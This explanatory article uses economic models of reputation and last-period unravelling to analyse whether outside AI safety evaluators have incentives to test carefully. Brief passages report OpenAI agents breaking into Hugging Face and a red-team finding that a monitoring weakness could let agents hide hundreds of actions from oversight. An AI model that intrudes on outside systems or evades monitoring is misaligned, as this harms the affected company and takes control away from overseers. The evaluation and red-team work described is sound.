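# Last-period problems and reputation when a catastrophe would end the market

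## How is reputation supposed to keep a safety tester honest?

Economists treat reputation as a way of getting people to keep promises that courts cannot easily enforce. A seller who could cheat a customer holds back because that customer, and others who hear about it, would take their business elsewhere. When no future dealings remain, the seller loses this incentive, which economists call the last-period problem. The problem takes an unusual form when an inspector's mistake could lead to an accident large enough to remove the customers, regulators and courts that might have punished the inspector for it. Organisations that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be in this position. Among other things, they look for systems that could help someone build a biological weapon or that could escape human control, and the worst outcomes of either could reach that scale.

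### What AI evaluators do, and who hires them

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour and reports what it finds. Its staff typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and study the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure what the system can do in fields such as hacking or biology. Others look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying, and still others examine the developer's safety procedures. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups tested GPT-5, launched in August 2025, for deception, offensive hacking, help in planning laboratory work and the ability to work alone for long periods. A developer can respond to bad results by postponing a release or adding safeguards,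 such as making the system refuse certain requests from the public.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that the field of AI safety testing employed only a few hundred people full time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), probably the best-known private evaluator, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which focuses on testing for deception, had 15 to 20. Most of the private groups are nonprofits (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026), and governments run a few evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

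Outside evaluations usually happen because a developer has agreed to one or has commissioned and paid for one, and the developer controls the terms either way, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline it, and states that no payment ever depends on the results. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to models and free use of them, according to its *Featured Research* page. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That arrangement is hard to reconcile with the minimum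 standard proposed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), that evaluators avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess.

Legislators have slowly begun to change this. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California set up a scheme in September 2026 for designating verification organisations, but Kalkar and colleagues note that it does not require developers to use one.

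### Why nobody can easily see how careful a test was

An evaluator therefore has two audiences. The developer decides whether to invite it back, while legislators, the developer's customers and the public rely on its report without paying for it. Neither audience can easily tell a careful test from a careless one.

Part of the difficulty is that "We found nothing dangerous" reads the same whether the evaluator searched for a month or an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluations often fail to uncover failures, and that the worst behaviour a test brings out is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. A later accident does not prove the tester was careless either, because a diligent one might have missed the same danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR how hard it is to make results mean much outside the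 test settings.

The terms of the work also limit what outsiders can see. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing rarely lasts more than a few weeks and often lasts only days, and the parties negotiate confidential contracts one at a time, so published reports often omit important details of method. In the excerpts OpenAI has released from its own agreements, an evaluator needs written approval before publishing, and the terms of the agreement are confidential.

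In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to attack the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The findings suggest that the two researchers worked hard, but a reader of the summary still has to take that largely on trust.

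Evaluators sometimes volunteer the limits of their work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site investigating. They acknowledged in their report that the volume of material had forced them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes this passage to criticize the investigation. The researchers deserve credit for disclosing the shortcut, but the problem is that the public relied on them to do so.

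Newer agreements are more open. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk staff. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto their findings and METR may publicly dispute any redaction, although evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need approval to publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research has agreed to list the questions it could not assess in a four-month engagement at OpenAI, which OpenAI announced in November. Readers can learn from disclosures like these how much a developer withheld, but it is much harder to check how thoroughly the evaluator used what it received.

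### Lost business as the threat

If nobody can inspect how carefully a test is done, the tester needs some other reason to be careful. The textbook answer is the threat of losing future business. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates the problem with a seller who can supply high or low quality and a buyer who can buy or stay away. If the buyer buys and the seller supplies high quality, each gains 5. If the seller supplies low quality instead, the seller gains 10 and the buyer loses 5. If the buyer stays away, both get nothing. In a single sale the seller would cheat, so the buyer stays away, and both end up worse off than they would have been with an honest sale.

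Repeated sales can make the trade work. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler gave the classic account in 1981, and Rasmusen recasts it as a game. Buyers permanently abandon any firm that has sold them low quality. Let p be the price, c the extra cost of high quality and r the interest rate per period. A firm that cheats collects p once, at the end of the period, which is worth p/(1 + r) today. A firm that stays honest collects p − c every period forever, which is worth (p − c)/r. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when p is at least (1 + r)c. The price must therefore exceed cost by at least rc. Buyers have reason to accept this markup, because a firm that earned nothing on honest sales would lose nothing by cheating.

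In this model all customers see the quality of everything sold at the end of each period. An evaluator's customers do not, so two probabilities have to enter. One is Δ, the extra chance of a missed danger when testing is careless, where a missed danger is one that was present in the system and that the evaluator failed to report. The other is d, the chance that people discover the miss and blame it on the evaluator. Let c now be the cost of careful testing, and let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of money next period. Finally, V is the continuation value: what staying in business with a good name is worth to the evaluator from the next period on, above its next best option. Careful testing pays when

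c ≤ δ × Δ × d × V

This is the diligence condition. The left side is what the evaluator saves by cutting corners once, and the right side is the future income it can expect to lose by doing so.

The following numbers are this reference's own illustration, not estimates for any real evaluator. Suppose careful testing costs 1 per period and the evaluator earns a profit of 2 per period after that cost. With δ = 0.9, this stream of profit is worth V = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Suppose also that carelessness raises the chance of missing a danger by 10 percentage points, so Δ = 0.1.

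| Chance that a miss is discovered and blamed (d) | Expected future loss from carelessness | Saving from carelessness | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.9 | 1 | Carelessness |
| 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.08 | 1 | Care |

The incentive reverses at a d of about 0.56. The evaluator's skill and the size of the danger are the same in both rows, and a modest change in the odds of getting caught is enough to cause the reversal.

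The evaluator also needs more profit to stay careful when lapses are hard to see. Rearranged, the condition gives a minimum profit of rc/(Δ × d) per period after paying for care. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate, r, of about 11 per cent. If every lapse came to light at once, as in Klein and Leffler's market, a profit of 0.11 would be enough. When Δ × d is only 0.05, as in the first row, the minimum is 2.22, twenty times higher and just above the 2 that the evaluator earns.

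The continuation value V = 20 rests on generous assumptions: the evaluator has no other use for its talents, one caught cutting corners never works again, and a careful one never loses its place. If even careful testing misses a danger in 2 per cent of periods, and customers punish those misses as harshly as misses caused by carelessness, then at d = 0.6 the continuation value drops to about 18, the expected loss from carelessness drops to about 0.97, and cutting corners becomes profitable again. The reward for careful work shrinks because customers cannot tell bad luck from carelessness.

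### Whose good opinion counts

Meeting the condition makes careful testing possible but does not guarantee it. Rasmusen points out that low quality is also always an equilibrium of the repeated game, because a seller has no reason to do better if buyers expect bad work whatever happens. Reputation works only where customers actually leave an evaluator that does bad work.

In AI evaluation, the customer who can leave is the developer, who may have reasons to prefer a lenient tester. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluators to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious, saying that assessors may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that would endanger their access to future models, since that access depends on good relations with developers.

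Suppose that when an evaluator reports a danger, the developer drops it with probability k. Careful testing leads to more such reports, so it now puts V at risk as well, and the condition becomes c ≤ δ × Δ × (d − k) × V. With d = 0.6 and V held at 20, a k of only 0.05 lowers the right side to 0.99, and careful testing is no longer worthwhile. If k is as large as d, no amount of future business makes it worthwhile, because the evaluator is as likely to lose that business by finding the danger as by missing it. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results protects the fee for the current job but not the next invitation, which matters more than money to a group such as METR that takes no fee.

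Evaluators differ from ordinary sellers, however. A nonprofit's V consists of grants, access, influence on policy and the standing of its staff, and much of this comes from people who want dangers found. Rasmusen also distinguishes two meanings of "reputation". A firm may supply good quality because it fears losing its good name, or it may have shown that it would do so even without a penalty for poor quality. Many AI testers took up the work because they worry about the dangers, and some would surely be careful even with no future business at stake. The diligence condition applies to the rest, and also to the careful ones when money, time or access runs short and care becomes harder.

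### Three ways for the market to end

The condition depends on V, which exists only while the market does. How the market ends matters as much as whether it ends.

The market may close on a date everyone knows in advance. V, the value of the tester's future business, then shrinks as the date approaches and is zero in the last period. Expecting misconduct in that period can lead to misconduct in earlier ones, which economists call unravelling.

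The market may instead end at an uncertain time that the evaluator's conduct does not affect. If the chance of it ending is the same in every period (a background hazard), V is smaller but does not shrink over time because, as Rasmusen explains, such a hazard acts like heavier discounting. If the date is uncertain but has a known upper limit, V shrinks as that limit approaches, much as it would before a fixed date.

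The evaluator's own conduct may also end the market. In a market-ending miss, the evaluator misses a danger whose harm destroys the market in which it could have been punished. The evaluator loses V after a survivable miss only if someone discovers the miss and blames the evaluator, whereas it always loses V after a market-ending miss. But a market-ending miss also removes everyone who could have imposed a further penalty, so the condition needs extra terms to show which effect is larger.

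## Why does a known last period undo reputation, and what can stop that?

Game theorists concluded that if everyone reasons far enough ahead, the prospect of future business gives an evaluator with a known closing date no incentive to be careful in any period, including the first. By this argument, the incentive is absent from the start instead of weakening gradually as the evaluator has less future business to lose. The argument rests on strong assumptions, and economists have found several ways to avoid its conclusion by relaxing them.

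### The chain store and its twenty rivals

The classic example is Reinhard Selten's *The chain store paradox* (1978). A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a rival shop, and each sees what happened to the ones before. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain store gets 5. If it enters, the store can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives both of them nothing.

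The store would like a reputation for starting price wars. If the first few entrants faced one, the others would presumably settle for their safe 1, and the store would collect 5 in each of their towns. Backward induction, which starts with the last town and works back to the first, tests whether this threat is credible.

In town 20 the store has no later competitors to deter. Sharing the market pays it 2 and a price war pays nothing, so it shares. Competitor 20 foresees this and enters, because entering pays 2 and staying out pays 1. In town 19 a price war would cost the store 2, which it could recover only by keeping competitor 20 out. But competitor 20 will enter whatever happens in town 19, so the store shares there too, and competitor 19 enters. The same reasoning applies to town 18, then to town 17, and so on back to the first, so the store shares in all 20 towns and earns 40.

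Selten compared this with a store that fights any competitor that enters the first 17 towns and shares the market only in the last three. If the threat keeps all 17 competitors out, the store earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them enter and meet a price war, it earns 41. Selten accepted that the induction was logically valid but doubted that people act on it. He suggested that they often decide by routine, or by imagining how events might unfold, without reasoning back from the end. Laboratory experiments have since tested how people behave.

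Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the paradox to the assumption that it is common knowledge that sharing is the store's best response to entry. Every competitor knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without limit. Because competitors are already certain of the store's motives, they learn nothing from its past behaviour. A competitor that has watched 18 price wars in a row still expects the store to share with it.

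The chain store game has another equilibrium, in which the store threatens to fight every entrant and nobody ever enters. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, sets it aside because the store would not carry out the threat if a rival did enter. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both players are tempted to cheat, and if the number of rounds is fixed and known, cheating in every round is the only outcome in which each player is doing as well as it can against the other.

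### An evaluator with a fixed number of engagements left

Suppose an AI evaluator is in the chain store's position. Its funding runs out on a published date, when it will close, and it has a fixed number of engagements before then. Careful testing is like the price war, since it costs money now and is profitable only through its effect on later customers.

In the last engagement the continuation value V is zero, so the right side of the diligence condition, c ≤ δ × Δ × d × V, is also zero and a self-interested evaluator cuts corners. Customers can anticipate this, and some may skip the last engagement while others may buy a test they expect to be superficial. The evaluator's record does not affect their choice, because it no longer predicts how carefully the evaluator will test. Conduct in the next-to-last engagement therefore has no effect on income from the last one, so V is zero there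 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier engagement, so the evaluator cuts corners from the first one onward.

Customers who never think about the closing date would slow this down. Suppose they keep hiring the evaluator on the usual terms until they discover a miss and blame the evaluator for it. With the numbers used earlier and d = 0.6, a careful evaluator earns 2 per engagement, and a careless one earns 3 but has a 6 per cent chance each time of being blamed for a miss.

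| Engagements left after this one | Continuation value V | Expected future loss from carelessness (0.9 × 0.06 × V) | Saving from carelessness | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Carelessness |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 1 | Carelessness |
| 5 | 11.0 | 0.60 | 1 | Carelessness |
| 10 | 15.8 | 0.85 | 1 | Carelessness |
| 17 | 18.3 | 0.99 | 1 | Carelessness |
| 18 | 18.5 | Just over 1 | 1 | Care |

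Even with trusting customers, then, the evaluator is careless in the last 18 engagements. If customers realise this and stop paying full price for those 18, the evaluator has less to lose in the engagement before them, so carelessness becomes profitable there too. The shrinking V and customers' foresight are separate problems, and some of the solutions below address only one of them.

### When nobody knows which engagement is the last

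Backward induction needs a last period to start from. Rasmusen considers a game without one, which ends with the same probability, θ, after every round. A player who has just finished round 50 expects as many further rounds as it did after round 1, so the chance of ending only lowers the discount factor, from δ to δ(1 − θ).

In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating players get 5 each per round, a player who cheats a cooperator gets 10 once, and after that both get nothing. Cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.9, it remains worthwhile as long as the chance θ that the game ends is no more than about 44 per cent per round.

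The evaluator in the illustration can tolerate a much smaller risk of closure. With d = 0.6, care is profitable only if the evaluator's discount factor is at least 0.893, so it can tolerate a background hazard of at most 0.8 per cent per period. If customers discovered every miss (d = 1), it could tolerate about 7 per cent. In Rasmusen's game, a player that cheats loses all its future income at once, whereas the evaluator usually gets away with a careless test. A small extra chance of closure can therefore make care unprofitable when misses are hard to trace.

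Rasmusen notes that the hazard can vary over time as long as it never grows too large, but a known upper limit on the game's length brings back the unravelling. The argument also assumes that the evaluator cannot influence θ, which is not true if its own miss could close the market.

A very small doubt about the length of the game can be enough to sustain cooperation. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss 2002) describes a theorem by Abraham Neyman (1999) in which the players are almost certain that the game will last exactly T rounds, but its length is not quite common knowledge. Neyman constructs beliefs and strategies under which they very probably cooperate in nearly all rounds. The construction needs some chance, however tiny, that the game lasts arbitrarily long, so it would not apply to an evaluator whose grant cannot outlast a statutory date.

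An open-ended future does not guarantee good conduct either. Under the folk theorem for infinitely repeated games, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium when players are patient enough and the chance of the game ending is small.

### Doubt about motives

In 1982 two pairs of economists relaxed Selten's assumption that everyone is certain of the store's motives. One pair, Kreps and Wilson, suppose in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that competitors see a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market. An ordinary store can then profit by imitating a strong one. Economists now call the character worth imitating a commitment type. An evaluator of this type would test carefully whatever the payoff.

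Their payoffs differ slightly from Selten's. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the store shares, and b − 1 if it enters and the store fights, with b between 0 and 1. An ordinary store gets 0 if it shares, −1 if it fights, and a, which is greater than 1, if the competitor stays out. Here q is the probability that competitors currently assign to the store being strong, and n is the number of competitors still to decide, including the one whose turn it is.

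The last competitor (n = 1) knows that an ordinary store will not fight, so it expects a price war with probability q. Its expected payoff from entering is b(1 − q) + (b − 1)q = b − q, so the competitor stays out if q is greater than b.

When two competitors remain, an ordinary store has a reason to fight, since a price war might persuade the last competitor that the store is strong. If q is below b, however, it cannot always fight. The last competitor would learn nothing from a price war that any store would start, so it would enter anyway and the store would have wasted its money. An ordinary store also cannot always share the market, because a price war would then prove that a store is strong, and starting one would be worth the cost. In equilibrium, an ordinary store fights just often enough that a price war raises the last competitor's belief that the store is strong to exactly b, where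 entering and staying out are equally good.

By Bayes' rule, the belief after a price war equals q divided by the total probability of a price war. For that belief to equal b, the total probability must be q/b. The next-to-last competitor stays out if this probability is greater than b, that is, if q is greater than b². By the same reasoning, a competitor with n rounds left, including its own, stays out if q is greater than bⁿ.

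Suppose competitors think there is a 1 per cent chance that the store is strong, and b = 0.5. Because 0.01 lies between 0.5⁷ (0.0078) and 0.5⁶ (0.0156), competitors stay out until six rounds remain. The competitor with six rounds left enters and faces a price war with probability 0.01/0.5⁵, or 32 per cent. If the store fights, the belief that it is strong rises to about 3 per cent, and the next competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out. If the store shares, everyone knows it is ordinary and the remaining five competitors all enter.

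The number of unprotected rounds does not depend on the length of the game. It is six whether the game has 20 rounds or 200. The table gives the number for other values.

| Belief that the store is strong | Unprotected rounds if b = 0.5 | Unprotected rounds if b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 21 |
| 1% | 6 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 65 |

Cutting the belief to a tenth of its size adds only three rounds in the first column. The temptation to enter, b, matters much more.

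Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result in a different way. Their store always finds a price war less profitable than sharing, but competitors allow for a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing. They can then learn something from its past conduct about what it will do next, so even a store that follows neither rule has a reason to fight early entrants. As competitors' doubts shrink towards zero, the chance that a price war would deter later entrants does not vanish, although price wars become very rare. A reputation is worth more, and a firm will pay more to acquire it, when the horizon is long and the firm discounts the future lightly.

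A store's reputation can deter entry even if every competitor knows its motives. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that every competitor might know the store is ordinary but be unsure whether the others know. The store may then fight one competitor to impress the others, and that possibility is enough to keep each of them out.

The result can fail if the store is impatient. If its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), an ordinary store shares the market at the first entry, and competitors stay out only if they believe with probability above b that the store is not ordinary. With a = 2, the discount factor would have to be below one third, which is very heavy discounting. Kreps and Wilson also have to assume that competitors never take a price war as a sign of weakness, because the game otherwise has stranger equilibria.

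Some AI evaluators would test carefully anyway, so a customer's initial belief that a given evaluator is a commitment type is probably well above 1 per cent, which helps reputation work. But a reputation for careful testing is slow to build, because hardly anyone can see whether a test was careful, whereas everyone can see a price war. In the illustration, a careless evaluator gets through each engagement without blame 94 per cent of the time. Even if a committed evaluator never missed anything, one clean engagement would raise the odds that an evaluator is committed by only about 6 per cent, and it would take roughly 11 in a row to double them. A self-interested evaluator therefore has less reason to invest in a reputation.

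Reputation can also work for the developer. Suppose a developer deals with many evaluators in turn, and each must decide whether to report a danger frankly or tone it down. If the developer drops a frank evaluator, it loses a competent tester. It may drop a few anyway, because later evaluators could keep quiet if they think there is even a small chance that it always punishes bad news. The developer is then in the position of the chain store, and the evaluators are its competitors. Kreps and Wilson also study the case where both sides have a reputation to protect. Each keeps fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give in first, so an evaluator known for frankness might or might not outlast a developer known for retaliation.

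### Keeping something to lose at the end

Unravelling starts because the last period has only one equilibrium outcome. Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that a fixed, known horizon does much less harm when the last period has more than one. According to Milchtaich and Weiss, it is enough that, for each player, the single game has two equilibria with different payoffs for that player (with three or more players, a technical condition on the range of possible payoffs also applies). If the game then lasts long enough, the players can achieve on average almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it.

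Suppose that after the last test the evaluator and the developer each decide whether to recommend the other publicly. If both do, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1, and if only one does, both get nothing. Mutual recommendation and mutual silence are both equilibria, so the two can agree to recommend each other after a clean record and to stay silent after a lapse. A lapse would then reduce the evaluator's payoff at this stage from 3 to 1. The threat of silence is believable because each does best to stay silent if the other does.

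This works well where lapses are visible, but in the illustration the chance of discovery and blame is only 6 per cent, so the gap between the good and bad endings would have to be about 18.5 to make up for the saving of 1 from careless testing. The bad ending also hurts the developer, so after a lapse both sides would be better off agreeing to forget it. The theorem does not apply where the last period has a single equilibrium payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

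Milchtaich and Weiss propose a different solution, in which cooperation changes what the players care about. In one version, each round of cooperation makes a player care a little less about its own payoff and a little more about the average payoff of everyone involved. After enough rounds, the player no longer wants to cheat, even in the last round.

Rasmusen's prisoner's dilemma, with a payoff of −5 for the player who gets cheated, can show the effect. Suppose each round of cooperation shifts a tenth of the weight a player puts on their own payoff to the average of both players' payoffs. In the last round of a 12-round game, cheating is worth 4.85 to a player who has cooperated throughout, and cooperating is worth 5, so both players cooperate to the end. If the game has only 11 rounds, cheating in the last one is worth 5.12, so both players cheat there and cooperation unravels back to the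 first round.

Something similar may happen among testers who come to identify with the purpose of their work. But the players in the model come to care about each other's payoffs, so the relationship between an evaluator and the developer that employs it is a closer parallel. An evaluator that becomes fond of its client may find it harder to report a danger, which could put the public at risk.

### When the chance of another round dwindles

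A market with no fixed closing date might still look less and less likely to continue. Douglas Bernheim and Aniruddha Dasgupta (1995) studied games in which the chance of another round falls towards zero. According to Salmi's *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024), they found how fast that chance can fall while the future can still influence present behaviour, for games where players choose from a continuous range of actions.

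The continuous range matters because a small effort can help one partner much more than it burdens the other. Suppose two partners each choose an effort e, which raises the other's payoff by e and lowers their own by e². A selfish partner in a single round would make no effort, though an effort of 0.01 would lower its payoff by only 0.0001. Suppose also that the chance of a second round is 1/2, the chance of a third after that is 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. The partners can still keep up efforts of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, as long as each stops for good if the other does. A partner that makes no effort in the first round gains 1/16 but gives up a 1/2 chance of future cooperation worth 1/8, which is an expected loss of 1/16. The gain and the expected loss are equal in every later round too.

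In this example, cooperation survives unless the chance of continuing is roughly squared every round (0.5, 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0039) or falls even faster. In that case, the partners make no effort from the start.

All-or-nothing choices lack this flexibility. If a careless test always saves 1, the diligence condition fails permanently once the chance of continuing drops low enough, because V has an upper limit. Cooperation then unravels from that date, just as it would from a fixed last engagement. Real testing probably lies between the two cases, since an evaluator can spend ten hours on a question or a hundred. But the cooperation that survives in the partners' game soon becomes tiny, and a test done with almost no effort is little better than no test.

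Cooperation also depends on how the chance of continuing declines. Milchtaich and Weiss give an example in which that chance falls along the way, so the players are willing to cooperate in the first and last rounds but not in one round in the middle. Because everyone sees that round coming, it can ruin cooperation in the rounds before it. Cooperation can be sturdier if the outlook varies from round to round. Salmi describes a result by Baye and Jansen (1996) in which players observe before each round how much the future is worth. They can cooperate when it is worth a lot and behave selfishly when it is worth little, provided that the bad rounds are very rare.

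### Exit dates that only one side knows

Organisations often know they are leaving before anyone else does. Salmi's job-market paper examines two partners who each know their own deadline for leaving, but not the other's. In each round, they choose whether to work or shirk. Working lowers a partner's own payoff by P and raises the other's by R, where R is greater than P. The partnership ends as soon as one of them leaves.

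If the two partners' end dates are unrelated, each partner shirks only in its own last round. It still works in the round before that, because the other partner probably expects to stay longer and will keep working next time if it sees no shirking now. This arrangement is stable if h² is at least P/R, where h is the chance that a given partner stays for another round, P is the cost of work and R is its value to the other side. The same condition would apply if neither partner knew its end date. When work costs 1 and is worth 2 to the other side, h has to be at least 0.71.

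The difficulty arises when the dates are related, as they would be for two colleagues in a firm heading for bankruptcy. Suppose the dates coincide with probability α and are otherwise independent. The simple strategy of working until the other side shirks is then viable only if α is below (R − P)/(R + P), or one third in the example. Above that level, a partner with two rounds left thinks the other probably also has two left, and so will shirk in the next round whatever happens in this one.

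Salmi's main result is that cooperation can survive even then, for any α short of certainty. As its date approaches, each partner begins to shirk at random in some rounds. If the other keeps working, that is evidence that its date is later, which gives the first partner a reason to keep working too. When the partners expect to be together for a long time, this uncertain phase is only a small part of the relationship, and both earn nearly as much as if they had cooperated throughout. Salmi concludes that an employer might do less damage to teamwork by telling workers privately about a coming closure than by announcing it. She expects the result to fail if the dates become more closely aligned over time or if the partners learn each other's dates by waiting.

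Keeping the closing date secret solves only part of the problem for an evaluator. Customers who do not suspect that it is about to close have no reason to discount its reports, so reputation does not unravel back to the first engagement. But the evaluator knows the date, so V still shrinks for it, as in the table above, where trusting customers received careful tests until the last 18 engagements. Those customers also could not tell which reports came from an evaluator about to close, whereas an announced date would at least warn them.

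### When a good name becomes worth cashing in

So far, a larger V has always made good conduct more attractive. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) show in *Tempting the Agent* that it may not when a good reputation also increases what its owner could gain by abusing it. They consider AI agents that sell services on blockchains (shared public ledgers), where an operator can abandon a disgraced identity and start a new one cheaply.

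In their model, an agent's customer rating and the length of the record behind it make up its reputation, which determines how much business customers entrust to it. An honest agent earns a fee on that business and spends money on quality to keep its rating up. A dishonest agent takes a share of everything entrusted to it, loses some or all of its reputation, and may pay to start again. A better reputation therefore increases both the future fees an agent could lose by cheating and the money it could take today.

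In the simplest version of the model, reputation barely changes from one job to the next and the agent does not have to put up a deposit. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and its fee is 5 per cent. If its volume of business stays constant, its current and future fees are together worth half of one period's volume. The temptation to cheat then grows with reputation if the agent can take 60 per cent of that volume by cheating, and shrinks if it can take only 40 per cent. With a fee of 10 per cent, the fees are worth a full period's volume, so a better reputation never makes cheating more tempting.

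Gatta and colleagues give general conditions under which the temptation to cheat rises with reputation, but even then the temptation may be too weak to make cheating worthwhile at any level of reputation. They also find that cheating is less attractive when an agent has to restart from scratch than when it can keep part of its old reputation.

An AI evaluator does not hold its clients' money, and its staff cannot easily shed their names, so the easy restart that worries Gatta and colleagues is mostly ruled out. But an evaluator could still sell lenient reports. A developer under pressure to release a model might offer far more for a reassuring report from a famous evaluator than from an unknown one, whether in fees, access or future work. This raises c in the diligence condition, because carelessness now brings in a reward as well as saving effort. With the illustration's figures, the expected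 loss from carelessness is 5.4 per cent of V. If the reward for one lenient report exceeds that share of V and grows in proportion to the evaluator's reputation, no increase in reputation will make care worthwhile.

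## How do people behave when they know or believe the end is near?

Selten thought backward induction was sound logic that people would not follow, and experiments partly support him. When people repeatedly play a game with a known last round, most learn to cooperate in the early rounds and cheat near the end. With practice they start cheating earlier, but this shift can be very slow, and in one long experiment it stopped. Less evidence exists about people who expect the world to end. It concerns how they handle money, so it is only indirect evidence of whether they would still do careful work.

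### Learning to cheat one round earlier

Selten and Stoecker ran one of the first careful tests, reported in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986). Thirty-five first-year students at the University of Bielefeld played 25 games of ten periods each, keeping the same anonymous partner throughout a game and changing partners for the next. In each period, both students chose a high or a low price. Two high prices earned them 60 pfennigs each, and two low prices earned them 10 each. A student who undercut a partner's high price earned 145, and the partner lost 50.

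The students first learned to cooperate, and then to stop cooperating sooner. In each of the first seven games, fewer than half of the pairs kept prices high for four periods in a row and then both charged low prices once either had undercut the other. In the last five games, 99 per cent of pairs did. The average period in which students planned to undercut their partner moved from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th, about one period earlier every seven games. By the last game, the average was 5.5 in one group and still 9.0 in another.

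These averages are partly estimates, because when one student cheated first, the experimenters couldn't observe when the other would have. They inferred it from the students' notes and stated expectations. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, who later reviewed the literature, add that the average covered different students from game to game, which could have produced some of the decline.

Selten and Stoecker explained the drift with a simple learning rule. A player whose partner cheated first will sometimes plan to cheat one period earlier next time. If both cheated in the same period, the player makes that change less often. A player who cheated first may plan to wait a period longer, since the partner might have gone on cooperating for a while.

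Whether cooperation lasts under this rule is very sensitive to how readily people react. If players plan to start cheating one period earlier with probability 0.1 after a tie, and one period later with probability 0.4 after cheating first, the outcome depends on how often those who were cheated plan to start earlier. When that probability is 0.264, a large population settles down with nearly everyone cheating in the last three periods, but at 0.265 nearly everyone ends up cheating in the first three. In a small group the rule eventually leads to complete non-cooperation, though this could take a very long time. Selten and Stoecker thought that small departures from the rule might halt the process, and they left open whether cooperation would disappear.

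### How the stakes affect cooperation

Later experimenters disagreed about whether practice makes people cheat earlier or later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one with 212 students at New York University, who played 20 or 30 games each. In both versions of the game, players earned 51 points each per round if they both cooperated and 39 each if they both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat got 63 points and the victim 22 in the mild version, and 87 and 5 in the harsh version. The games lasted four or eight rounds, and the players knew which.

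Backward induction predicts cheating throughout in all four combinations. To predict what people would do, the experimenters asked how much a player must trust the partner for cooperation to be worth trying. In the mild game with eight rounds, if the partner either always cheats or cooperates until cheated, the answer depends on what cooperation gains or loses against each type. Against a cooperative partner, cooperating throughout earns 8 × 51 = 408, while cheating from the start earns 63 + 7 × 39 = 336, so cooperation gains 72. Against a partner who always cheats, cooperating in the first round loses 17. If p is the probability that the partner is cooperative, the two strategies do equally well when 72p = 17(1 − p), which gives p = 19 per cent.

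| Version | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| Mild, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Harsh, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Harsh, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |

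The two middle rows, the harsh eight-round game and the mild four-round game, are the most informative. The eight-round game requires more steps of reasoning, but both games require the same confidence in a partner, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. A longer future therefore seems to encourage cooperation mainly because it makes cooperation more valuable, rather than because people find it hard to reason back through many rounds, as many researchers had supposed.

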